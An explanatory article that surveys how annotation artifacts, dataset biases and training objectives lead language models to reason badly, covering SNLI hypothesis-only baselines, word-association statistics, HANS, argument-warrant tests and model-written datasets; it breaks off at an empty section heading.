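# Reasoning failures of language models and their roots in annotation artifacts and dataset biases

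## How could training data make a language model reason badly?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing, mostly from the internet, by adjusting its parameters (internal numbers, often billions of them) until it predicts well how a piece of text continues. They do not write rules of grammar or logic into it. ChatGPT and similar assistants are language models with some further training. Because almost everything these systems can do comes from training, researchers often look for the cause of a model's bad reasoning in its training text.

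Reasoning failures can be very simple. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, describe a user who wants a car washed, lives 50 metres from the car wash and asks whether to walk or drive. The widely used models Gemini and DeepSeek recommended walking because the distance is short, overlooking that the car has to be there too. Wu and colleagues assembled 1,145 questions with a hidden impossibility, and the best of the twelve models they tested, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the error in 54.8% of cases. They kept questions that a strong model had already failed, so this figure does not estimate how often such errors happen in ordinary use. When they took some of the failed questions and asked for the overlooked fact on its own, the models could often supply it, so a lack of knowledge does not explain those errors.

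One explanation attributes a large part of language models' reasoning errors to three features of the data. The people who wrote the text sometimes reasoned badly, the people who built labelled datasets accidentally left clues to the right answers, and some words and claims appear in writing far more often than others. This explanation is attractive partly because it suggests that better data would fix the errors.

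### How a model learns from text

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict words in one of two ways. In next-word prediction, which most current models use, the model receives the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). In masked-word prediction, which Google used for its 2018 model BERT, the model fills in words that have been hidden in a passage. Neither method requires people to label the data, because the original text contains the answers. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters slightly so that the word that actually appears in the text gets a higher probability next time.

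Training a language model to predict text does not involve checking whether a sentence is true or an argument is sound. If most people who begin a sentence a certain way end it with a falsehood, the model is trained to predict that falsehood.

Fine-tuning comes afterwards and uses a smaller, chosen dataset. Around 2018 this usually meant training on thousands of labelled examples of a single task. Today it more often means training on instructions paired with good answers, followed by training that favours the answers human raters prefer. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) point out that next-word prediction takes up far more of the training than instruction tuning, and they conjecture that it therefore shapes a model's basic nature more.

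### Inference, validity and truth

Much of the research on reasoning in language models has used a task called natural language inference, or NLI. The model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) reprints the sample given to the annotators of SNLI, a large NLI dataset. The premise is that two dogs are running through a field. It entails that there are animals outdoors, contradicts the claim that the pets are sitting on a couch, and leaves open whether some puppies are running to catch a stick.

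Entailment in this everyday sense is looser than what logicians call validity. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, whether or not any of them is actually true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives a valid argument in which every statement is false: every toaster is made of gold, and anything made of gold is a time-travel device, so every toaster is a time-travel device. The same article gives an invalid argument in which every statement was true when John Paul II was pope: all popes live at the Vatican, and John Paul II lives at the Vatican, so he is a pope. The conclusion doesn't follow, because someone who isn't a pope, such as a gardener, could also live there. The flaw is easier to see in another argument of the same form, "All basketballs are round; the Earth is round; therefore, the Earth is a basketball."

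A fallacy is a common form of argument whose premises do not support its conclusion. The pope example also shows that fallacies persist because people easily overlook faulty reasoning when the conclusion is plausible. Psychologists call this effect of plausibility on judgements of validity the content effect, or belief bias. It matters for language models because a model that has absorbed many true statements could pass many tests of logic by recognising true conclusions.

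### Three things called bias

The word "bias" has at least three meanings in this literature. Social bias is prejudice about groups of people, such as a model's tendency to make nurses female and engineers male. Cognitive bias is a systematic departure from sound judgement on any subject. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) gives the example of the framing effect, in which a model may favour a treatment with a 90% survival rate over one with a 10% mortality rate, though the two descriptions are equivalent.

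Dataset bias is any skew in the data that links features irrelevant to the task with the answer. If nearly every hypothesis containing "not" is labelled "contradiction", the dataset is biased, even if no annotator was prejudiced or confused. When the skew comes from the way people wrote or labelled the examples, it is called an annotation artifact. A model that learns to use the skew has learned a shortcut, a rule that works only while the skew is present.

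Cognitive biases are also hard to measure. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that the latest commercial models no longer make the classic errors on the standard psychological tests. However, the models may be recognising famous problems from their training text rather than showing better judgement.

### The diagnosis of 2020

The thesis about training data got a compact statement from two researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and one at the Allen Institute for AI. Betz, Voigt and Richardson (2020), in *Critical Thinking for Language Models*, set out to explain why models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3 did so poorly on reasoning tasks. Their opening paragraph contains an argument that runs roughly like this:

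1. People tend to commit errors in reasoning, and their critical thinking skills are limited.
2. Fallacies and biases are therefore everywhere in the texts people write, and online debates are often of low argumentative quality.
3. Language models pick up social biases, such as those about gender and race, from their training data, and they pick up annotation artifacts as well.
4. It is no wonder, then, that they pick up reasoning flaws too.
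5. So there is an "obvious remedy": make sure that the training text contains enough examples of sound reasoning.

Betz and colleagues then tried the remedy by training GPT-2 on computer-generated valid arguments. They used the diagnosis as motivation but did not test it. Success with the remedy would not confirm the diagnosis, because practice in logic could equally help a model that had seen too few arguments of any kind.

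The move to step 4 is weak because it rests on an analogy between quite different things. A model that repeats a sexist sentence from a web page is copying a sentence that is itself bad. With annotation artifacts, the problem lies in how the examples are distributed, and, as Gururangan and colleagues stress, no single example is made incorrect. Artifacts also arise in labelled datasets for fine-tuning, whereas GPT-2 learned from ordinary web pages. And the two studies that Betz and colleagues cite for reasoning flaws, by Kassner and Schütze and by Talmor and colleagues, found among other things that models mishandle simple negation. It would be odd if models had learned this from human writers, who commit plenty of fallacies but seldom confuse a sentence with its denial.

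*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) still makes this diagnosis. It starts from the premise that human judgement is prone to error, and argues that models reproduce the known cognitive biases, often in exaggerated form. It adds that training on human preferences may spread bias further. Simple copying does not easily explain the exaggeration, since a model that faithfully copied human judgement should be about as biased as people are.

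### Three routes from data to error

The 2020 argument conflates at least three ways data could produce bad reasoning. Each requires different evidence, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

Imitation best fits the argument that training data can make a model reason badly. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) coined the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that is likely under the model's training distribution. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3 replied that you will have seven years of bad luck, while the smallest gave a true but useless answer about mirrors reflecting light. The paper contrasts this with GPT-3's answer to 1241 × 123, which was 14812 (the product is 152,643). GPT-3 made that error because it had not learned multiplication well enough, not because it had been taught the wrong answer. Better learning should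 therefore reduce arithmetic slips and increase imitative falsehoods, and among the models of 2021 the largest were generally the least truthful on these questions. A superstition is a false belief rather than a fallacy, but a model would learn a bad argument that many people write down in the same way.

Testing imitation directly requires knowing what a model saw in training. For programming, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026), in *Model See, Model Do?*, took 16,899 pairs of a one-line bug and its fix, and searched for both versions in the public code collection on which the models had trained. The models reproduced bugs most often when the collection contained only the buggy version, as one would expect from imitation. But they also produced the bug more often than the fix when the collection contained only the fix, which copying particular lines cannot explain. Al-Kaswan and colleagues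 suggest that bugs look "natural" to a model because they resemble common coding mistakes. The models would then be imitating general patterns in code rather than particular lines.

There is also some evidence that models copy behaviour with little regard to what it means. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 that two invented currencies had equal value and that people prefer 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas. The larger amount is enough to explain that preference, but the models still leaned towards the currency that people had chosen. In another experiment, the models read abstracts of research on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. The stronger the loss aversion in the abstract, the stronger it was in the models' own choices, even though the text described it as a bias. Both experiments used prompts rather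 than training, and the loss-aversion prompt included an instruction to use only the information provided, which encourages copying. Still, the results raise some doubt about remedies that rely on texts explaining what is wrong with a fallacy.

Dataset construction can leave clues to the right label even if everyone involved reasoned correctly. For SNLI, crowd workers (people paid online for short tasks) read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. One premise described a woman selling bamboo sticks, and for the contradiction label a worker wrote that she is not taking money for any of her sticks. Adding "not" is a quick way to contradict a sentence, and enough workers used negation that it became a sign of the label. A model could learn this shortcut instead of comparing the two sentences, and more correct examples from the same workers would have taught it the same thing. Gururangan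 and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, and it chose the right label for 67% of SNLI, against 34.3% for always guessing the most common label.

Even without mistakes or annotators' clues, training data can make a model reason badly if some calculations appear in it much more often than others. McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, and it gave the correct answer, 622.4. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2. The two calculations are equally hard, but the first uses the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, which appears all over the internet.

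Models of 2026 show a similar pattern with riddles. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, changed the second Friday to Monday, which removed the trick. Nine models averaged 84.9% on 30 real riddles but 50.7% on versions altered in this way, mostly because they kept looking for a trick. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the worse it did on the altered version. None of the models ran in its extended-reasoning mode, which might well have helped. People scored 50.5% on the real riddles and 80.5% on the altered ones. Because the models' characteristic mistake was the reverse of the human one, they are unlikely to have learned it by imitating human errors.

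Frequency in the training data can also distort inference. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) summarises earlier work on natural language inference (NLI) in which models judged a hypothesis by whether it was attested in the pretraining text instead of whether the premise supported it. This behaviour looks much like human belief bias, but models need not have learned it from text in which people showed that bias.

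### The rival explanations

According to McCoy and colleagues, a language model is shaped by the task it trains on, the text it trains on and its architecture, meaning the design of the network. Bad reasoning could therefore come from the task or the architecture rather than the text.

Part of the case that the training objective causes errors is mathematical. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that pretraining would lead to errors even if the training text contained none. A model that is bad at telling valid statements from plausible errors must also be bad at the harder task of writing valid statements. Its rate of generating errors is at least about twice its rate of misclassifying statements. For example, birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has not learned a particular birthday cannot tell the right date from the other 364, but a model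 that fits the general patterns of language will still produce a date. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text occur there exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. The proof uses a broad definition of "error", but it applies most clearly to factual errors rather than faulty inference.

The birthday result also shows that objective and data are hard to separate, since "occurs exactly once" is a fact about the text. Likewise, the skew in the Celsius formula is in the text, but it affects arithmetic because next-word prediction favours probable strings, even in tasks where probability should not matter, as *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) puts it. Changing the objective late in training helps only partly. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* that o1, an OpenAI model optimised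 for reasoning, did better than its predecessors but remained sensitive to how probable the text was.

A model's architecture could cause reasoning errors regardless of its training data. Most current models process each token using only the tokens before it, a restriction called causal masking. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) attributes some effects of the order of information to this restriction. A model affected in this way could give different answers when the same facts appear in a different order, even if its training text contained no reasoning errors.

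## How do annotation artifacts get into a dataset, and how are they detected?

Annotation artifacts are easier to trace than other data problems that might damage reasoning, because researchers can read the annotators' instructions and count the words the annotators wrote. Much of the evidence comes from the Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) corpus. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* because existing hand-labelled datasets were too small for training neural networks.

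### How crowd workers wrote SNLI

Bowman and colleagues recruited about 2,500 crowd workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker read the caption of a photo, without seeing the photo, and wrote three alternative captions: one that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The original caption became the premise, and the new ones became hypotheses labelled "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction". The resulting dataset contained 570,152 labelled pairs.

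In earlier datasets, annotators could not tell whether two sentences were about the same event. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both describe the same event. SNLI solved this problem by using photo captions, because two captions of one photo describe the same scene. Its labels were also reliable. Bowman and colleagues collected four more labels per pair for about a tenth of the pairs, and at least three of the five labels agreed in 98% of cases. Careless labelling therefore explains little of what went wrong with SNLI.

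The artifacts arose because workers had freedom in what they wrote. A worker who needed a false caption could think about the particular scene or use a formula that works for nearly any scene. One of the randomly chosen examples in the SNLI paper pairs a premise about a man inspecting a uniform with the contradiction "The man is sleeping." This works for many photographs because the people in them are usually doing something a sleeping person can't do. The guidelines warned workers not to reuse one sentence for many captions, but this couldn't stop different workers from independently thinking of the same idea.

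### Predicting the label without the premise

The standard way to detect such habits is a partial-input baseline, a model that receives only part of each example. A model that sees only the hypothesis should not be able to tell whether it follows from the premise, so accuracy well above chance points to a clue in the hypothesis itself. Gururangan and colleagues got 67.0% of SNLI right from the hypotheses alone with fastText, a simple classifier that uses the words and pairs of neighbouring words in a text. On MultiNLI, a later dataset whose premises come from fiction, letters, telephone conversations and other sources, the same classifier scored 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets, against about 35% for always choosing the most common label. More varied premises seem to weaken the clues without removing them.

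Gururangan and colleagues then looked for the workers' writing habits that led to these scores. Besides negation, the words "sleeping" and "cat" were strong signs of contradiction, the latter probably because SNLI has many photos of dogs. Workers often wrote neutral hypotheses by adding a detail that the caption left open. They described someone as "tall" or "sad", or supplied a motive, such as a woman selling bamboo sticks "to help provide for her family". They wrote entailed hypotheses by making the caption vaguer, replacing "dog" with "animal", "guitar" with "instrument", and exact numbers with "some" or "at least".

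Hypothesis length also hinted at the label. Neutral hypotheses had a median length of nine tokens, while 60% of entailed ones had seven or fewer. Some workers apparently produced entailments just by deleting words from the premise, since 8.8% of entailed hypotheses used only words found there, compared with 0.2% for the other two labels.

The workers' instructions probably started some of these habits. They contained a single example, about two dogs in a field. Its entailed caption, "There are animals outdoors", replaces "dogs" with "animals", drops the number and uses "outdoors", and all three features became typical of entailment in SNLI. Its neutral caption contains a purpose clause, "to catch a stick". Gururangan and colleagues inferred the influence from this resemblance and did not test it by giving other workers a different example.

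Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a neural hypothesis-only model on each of ten datasets. On four it did no better than always choosing the most common label. It did better on these six:

| Dataset | Origin of the hypotheses | Hypothesis-only accuracy | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Crowd workers | 69.0% | 34.3% |
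| MultiNLI (development set) | Crowd workers | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SPR | Templates filled from older annotations | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| SciTail | Science questions turned into statements | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| JOCI | Automatic generation | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| FN+ | Premises with one word replaced | 61.1% | 57.5% |

The gains were largest where people had written the hypotheses for the dataset, but automatic construction also left clues to the label. In FN+, a program swapped a word for a supposed paraphrase, and the bad swaps often produced broken English such as "That is the way the system creations". Bad grammar was apparently a sign that a hypothesis was not entailed. Poliak and colleagues checked samples of the model's correct answers by hand and found that 88% of the hypotheses labelled as entailed were grammatical, compared with 20% of those labelled as not entailed.

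SPR shows that a hypothesis-only model can score well when ordinary knowledge, rather than a quirk in the writing, makes the premise unnecessary. Its hypotheses attribute properties to the participants in an event. The model correctly accepted "Mr. Falls was sentient" and rejected the same claim about a campaign, which anyone could do without the premise by knowing that people are sentient and campaigns are not.

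The same ambiguity affects multiple-choice tests of current models, where the partial input is usually the answer options without the question. According to *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025), models sometimes succeed by inferring the missing question and answering it, which takes real knowledge. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flawed test questions, has three language models vote on the answer from the options alone. It flags a shortcut only if they get the answer right and the question inferred from the options differs from the real one.

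### Annotators' mental shortcuts

Gururangan and colleagues inferred the workers' habits from the finished text. Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022), in *Cascading Biases*, studied the annotators as well. They collected 1,225 multiple-choice questions about Wikipedia passages from 73 people, and recorded how long each question took and which keys the writer pressed. They looked for signs of low effort, such as finishing quickly, copying phrases from the passage, taking the answer from its first or last sentence, or entering the correct answer as the first option. They connect the last of these with the availability heuristic, the tendency to rely on whatever comes to mind most easily, because a person who has just thought of a question already has its answer in mind.

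Of these annotators, 49 also took versions of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions tempt people into a quick but wrong answer. Their scores correlated moderately with several of the signs of low effort. Models given only part of the input, such as the passage without the question, also did better on questions written by annotators who relied heavily on shortcuts.

Training on questions from annotators who used shortcuts heavily made models slightly worse at answering everyone else's. When annotators were ranked by a combined measure of shortcut use, a model trained on questions from the top third scored 83.4% on the remaining questions, compared with 86.9% when the training annotators were chosen at random. The heavy shortcut users also wrote more invalid questions, which may account for part of the difference. The study covers only one kind of task.

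This is fairly direct evidence that human cognitive shortcuts can affect a model through its data. However, the model's errors need not resemble the annotator's. An annotator who always enters the correct answer first teaches a model to choose the first option, but the model does not acquire the availability heuristic.

### Measuring individual words

A partial-input baseline can detect a clue but not identify it. To identify it, researchers measure how strongly each word is associated with each label. For example, if a dataset has 1,200 hypotheses, 400 for each label, and 40 of the 50 hypotheses containing "nobody" are contradictions, then "nobody" would be strongly associated with contradiction.

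Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, label) = ln [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

In the example, the word and the label occur together in 40 of 1,200 hypotheses, or 1 in 30. If they were unrelated, the expected proportion would be 50/1,200 × 1/3, or 1 in 72. The ratio is 2.4, so the PMI is ln 2.4, or about 0.88, where zero would mean no association.

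PMI ignores the amount of evidence. A word that occurs in only five hypotheses, four of them contradictions, also has a PMI of 0.88, though this could easily be luck. Gururangan and colleagues addressed this by adding 100 to the raw counts. If each combination of word and label gets 100 extra occurrences, the PMI of "nobody" falls to about 0.18 and that of the rarer word to 0.02. This sensibly ranks "nobody" higher, but the choice of 100 is arbitrary.

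Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed a statistical test instead:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences that have the label, and p₀ is the share expected without bias, which is 1/3 for three equally common labels. For "nobody" in the example, z = (0.8 − 1/3) / √((1/3)(2/3)/50) = 7.0, so the observed share is seven standard errors above the expected one. For the word that occurs five times, z is only 2.2.

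SNLI contains about 28,000 different words, so a few would look suspicious by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level (here 0.01) by the number of tests. With this correction, a word needs a z of roughly 5 to count as an artifact. The word "nobody" meets this threshold, but the rarer word does not.

The z-statistic also picks out common words that are slightly skewed toward one label, which have a low PMI. If a word occurs in 30,000 hypotheses and 40% of them are neutral, its PMI for that label is 0.18, but its z is above 24. In SNLI, "for" and "to" have the highest z for the neutral label, which fits the workers' habit of adding a purpose. The word with the highest z for entailment is "there", the first word of the entailed caption in the instructions.

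Both formulas work on phrases as well as words. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that every hypothesis with the phrase "nobody is" was a contradiction. But researchers still have to decide what to count. In *UNMASK* (2026), a language model reads batches of unlabelled training examples and suggests surface patterns that seem irrelevant to the task. It writes each pattern as a logical expression that a computer can check against every text, so the search can cover structural patterns that nobody had thought of.

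### Should any single word predict the label?

The z-test assumes that in an unbiased dataset every word would occur equally often with every label. Gardner and colleagues defend this with the idea of a competency problem, a task in which no single feature, such as the presence of one word, gives any information about the label. They argue that language understanding is such a task, because the meaning of a sentence depends on how its words combine. They therefore consider every correlation between a single word and a label spurious. For example, "amazing" is more common in favourable film reviews than in unfavourable ones, but a reviewer may negate it or use it sarcastically.

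They also give a simple model of how human bias creates such correlations. A writer draws examples for a two-label task from an unbiased source, in which "amazing" is equally common in positive and negative reviews. If a negative review contains the word, the writer rejects it with probability r and draws another example. The writer therefore keeps all the positive reviews containing "amazing" but only a fraction 1 − r of the negative ones, so the expected positive share among reviews with the word is 1/(2 − r). This share is one half when r = 0 and two thirds when r = 0.5.

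Collecting more examples from the same writers makes the skew easier to detect, because z grows with the square root of n, but it does not bring this share back to one half. So when Gardner and colleagues say that larger datasets have more artifacts, they mean that more artifacts are statistically detectable, not that the artifacts are stronger.

The assumption is controversial. In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) considers the sentence "the pizza was amazing" in a collection of reviews where both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with positive opinions. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually leaves the opinion unchanged, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Other reviewers could easily dislike pizza, but they are unlikely to use "amazing" as an insult. The correlation with "pizza" is an accident of who wrote the reviews, while the correlation with "amazing"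 comes from the word's meaning.

Eisenstein also shows that the competency condition, under which no single word predicts the label, is almost impossible to meet. Even in a toy language, it holds only if negated and plain statements are equally common, so that people write "wasn't delicious" as often as "was delicious". Real writers do not do that, and this is not a bias in any ordinary sense. Eisenstein concludes that statistics cannot identify the harmful correlations without knowledge of the task.

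This objection applies even to the best-known artifact in SNLI. Adding "not" to a hypothesis often changes whether the premise supports it, so negation, unlike "pizza", is relevant to the label. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) separates features that have no effect on the label from those that affect it without determining it, and argues that the latter are more common in language tasks. In SNLI, "not" is a problem because it predicts contradiction far more reliably than its meaning justifies.

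By contrast, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that the condition is too weak to guarantee understanding. In their example, a training set has four phrases: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so the dataset meets the condition. Yet a model could memorise the four pairs and then classify "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good". Requiring every combination of words to be uninformative would fix this, but it would leave the model nothing to learn from.

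A high z is therefore best treated as a reason to inspect a word. The link between "cat" and contradiction is clearly an artifact, since mentioning a cat doesn't make a sentence false, but "amazing" predicts approval mostly because of its ordinary meaning.

### Datasets written by language models

Language models are cheaper than crowd workers and don't get tired, so developers increasingly use them instead. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) tested whether this removes the artifacts. They gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the instructions that the SNLI workers had received, and each model wrote hypotheses for a third of the training premises. They then trained BERT on the hypotheses alone. It reached 72% accuracy on the human-written data, 86% on Mistral's, 91% on Llama's and 96% on GPT-4's.

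Repetition explains GPT-4's result. Poor labelling does not, since its labels were as accurate as the human ones in a manual check. The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions, over a fifth of the total. It works the same way "sleeping" did for the crowd workers, since someone in a pool can't also be hiking. The models also shared the crowd workers' other habits, using vague words for entailment and inventing motives for neutral hypotheses. A classifier trained on the human-written hypotheses did better on GPT-4's (88%) than on new human ones (72%).

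Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, a longer version of the study, suggest that the models copied features of the example in the prompt. "Someone" and "catch", two words that helped identify Llama's neutral hypotheses, both appear in that example. This makes it more plausible that the example influenced the human workers too. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because about 2,500 people wrote SNLI, while a single model wrote each of these datasets. Each model wrote every answer without access to its earlier ones, so it could not avoid repeating itself. All three models also date from 2023.

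Newer evidence comes from multiple-choice benchmarks. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to pick the correct option without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions with four options, compared with 25% for guessing. MMLU-Pro has ten options, including some wrong answers that GPT-4 Turbo added to make the test harder. The model scored 41% there, compared with 10% for guessing. It scored 61% on an imitation of MMLU in which a language model wrote all the questions and options. The benchmarks also differ in other ways, so these scores do not isolate the effect of having a model write the options, but they give no sign that doing so reduces artifacts.

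Model-written wrong answers also occur in data for training models to reason. Xin (2026), in *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*, examined GooseReason-0.7M, a set of 700,000 multiple-choice questions. For each question, its developers removed a passage from a real document and had a language model write plausible but wrong replacements, so the correct option is always the original text. A model could in principle learn to recognise the original text instead of solving the problem.

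Xin first tried to distinguish real options from model-written ones using five surface statistics, such as the share of rare words. The classifier ranked a real passage above a model-written one 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It did worse than chance on programming questions. In all ten programming questions Xin inspected, the wrong options were copies of the correct code with one small change, such as "<" in place of ">", so their style was almost identical.

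Xin then trained one small model on the original data and another on a version with the differences in style removed. The first model was no more easily misled by an option's style than the second, which suggests that a model does not necessarily use a clue in its training data. But the training was very short. Afterwards, the first model answered only 28.3% of the original four-option questions correctly, when guessing would get about 25%, so it may not have had time to learn the shortcut either.

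## Do models rely on artifacts instead of reasoning, and do current ones still?

A hypothesis-only baseline shows that a dataset contains a clue, but a model that receives both sentences may ignore the clue and compare the sentences properly. Researchers test this with examples where using the clue and comparing the sentences properly lead to different answers.

### Easy and hard examples

Gururangan and colleagues built such a test from existing data. They called a test example "easy" if their hypothesis-only classifier had labelled it correctly and "hard" if it had not. They then tested three of the best NLI models of the time, giving them both the premise and the hypothesis. The strongest, DIIN, scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. On the MultiNLI test set with the same kinds of text as the training data, DIIN scored 87.6% on the easy part and 64.1% on the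 hard part, while the weakest model, DAM, scored 85.3% and 55.8%.

These gaps suggest that clues in the hypotheses helped the models. But a model that used only the classifier's clues would have got every hard example wrong, so DIIN must often have used the premise. The hard examples may also be harder for unrelated reasons, such as unusual wording. A cleaner test would change only the clues in each example.

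### Balancing the cue words

Niven and Kao (2019) ran a test of this kind on BERT in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*. Each example in their dataset has a claim, a reason and two possible warrants. A warrant is the unstated assumption that connects the reason to the claim. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that all other search engines do. BERT chose the correct warrant 77% of the time in its best run, only three points below the average for people with no training in the task.

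Niven and Kao doubted that BERT had the necessary world knowledge, so they looked for clues in the warrants. In 64% of the examples, exactly one of the two warrants contained the word "not", and that warrant was correct 61% of the time. Other common words gave weaker clues. When they trained BERT on the warrants alone, its best run still reached 71% accuracy, although there is no argument to assess without a claim or a reason.

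They then removed the clues. The wrong warrant in this dataset always supports the opposite claim, so they could add a copy of each test example with the claim negated and the correct answer switched. For example, when the claim becomes that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the correct warrant becomes that all other search engines redirect to it. Each warrant is now correct once and wrong once, so a model that ignores the claim gets exactly half the answers right. BERT averaged 50%, and its best run reached 53%.

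Niven and Kao conclude that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". This is fair for BERT fine-tuned on this dataset, which has only 1,210 training examples, but BERT might have learned more from better data. They also found that BERT relied less on "not" than simpler models did, because it had learned when other cues were more useful. A more capable model may therefore still use shortcuts, but subtler ones.

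### Three rules about word overlap

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, guessed which rules a model might learn from MultiNLI and wrote examples on which those rules fail. They considered three rules, each a special case of the one above it in this table:

| Rule | Premise | Wrong conclusion | MultiNLI examples for and against the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap: the premise entails any sentence made of its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 and 261 |
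| Subsequence: the premise entails any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 1,274 and 72 |
| Constituent: the premise entails any complete grammatical unit in it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 1,004 and 58 |

The HANS test set contains 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. The rules give the right answer for only half of the pairs. Four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, were nearly always right on that half. On the other half they mostly scored below 10%, when guessing would give 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs that only swap subject and object, where the error is to infer from "The judge called the lawyer" that the lawyer called the judge.

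Scores this far below chance are stronger evidence than the gap between easy and hard examples. A model that was guessing would score around 50%, whereas a score near zero requires consistently applying a wrong rule. *UNMASK* reports that BERT still shows this pattern. When trained in the ordinary way, it scores 84.6% on MultiNLI but averages 9.5% on the HANS pairs where the lexical overlap rule fails.

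The models probably did not learn these rules by imitating human mistakes. Crowd workers scored 76% on a sample of HANS, and they did equally well whether or not the rules gave the right answer. Three linguists averaged 97%.

### Why training favours shortcuts

Training adjusts a model to lower its loss, which is higher when the model gives less probability to the correct labels. Training can therefore reinforce any rule that lowers the loss, whether or not the rule involves reasoning.

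The counts in the table show how little MultiNLI does to discourage the lexical overlap rule, which is right in 2,158 of the 2,419 cases to which it applies, or 89%. Suppose a model gives entailment a probability of 0.892 in all these cases and the alternative 0.108. Its average loss on them is

−(0.892 ln 0.892 + 0.108 ln 0.108) ≈ 0.34

These cases make up 0.6% of the 392,702 training examples, so learning enough grammar to get all of them right would lower the average training loss by only about 0.002. By comparison, a model that gives each of the three labels equal probability has a loss of about 1.1.

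Even the 261 counterexamples are weak evidence against the rule. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle these with another shortcut, answering "contradiction" whenever it finds that pattern, and it could memorise the remaining 128.

McCoy and colleagues mainly blame the training data, because earlier work had shown that BERT can identify the subject of a sentence. When they added 30,000 examples like those in HANS to the training data, BERT did very well on the test, so it could learn the distinctions. The model's design also matters, since SPINN, which receives each sentence's grammatical structure as part of its input, did better on some of the HANS pairs than two of the other models trained on the same data.

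Models can learn to rely on a clue that is not perfectly reliable. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) studied models that learned when to use a search tool through reinforcement learning, which favours behaviour that earns a reward. An irrelevant cue in the prompt coincided with a type of task in a chosen share of the training examples. The cue led models to make needless searches on maths problems when that share was 80% or more, but this largely disappeared at 70% or less. The threshold may differ for other cues and longer training.

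Shortcuts can also develop when the training text shows every step of the reasoning. In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026), small models learned to calculate (a − b) × c, keeping only the remainder after division by 38. The training examples worked out a − b first. But when c is 0, the answer is 0 whatever a and b are, and a few other values of c also make 0 a likely answer. The models relied more on a shortcut that skips the first step when c had one of these values. This clue comes from the arithmetic rather than from an annotator.

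*Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) gives the same general explanation for shortcuts in large language models, that some training examples lower the loss efficiently without teaching reasoning that generalises. The paper assumes this explanation and does not test it separately. Shortcuts also make progress hard to interpret. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) notes that a recent study by Chen and colleagues achieved large gains in causal reasoning by fine-tuning on artificial data, but that the study did not check whether the models had learned to reason or had found a shortcut.

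### From BERT to GPT-4

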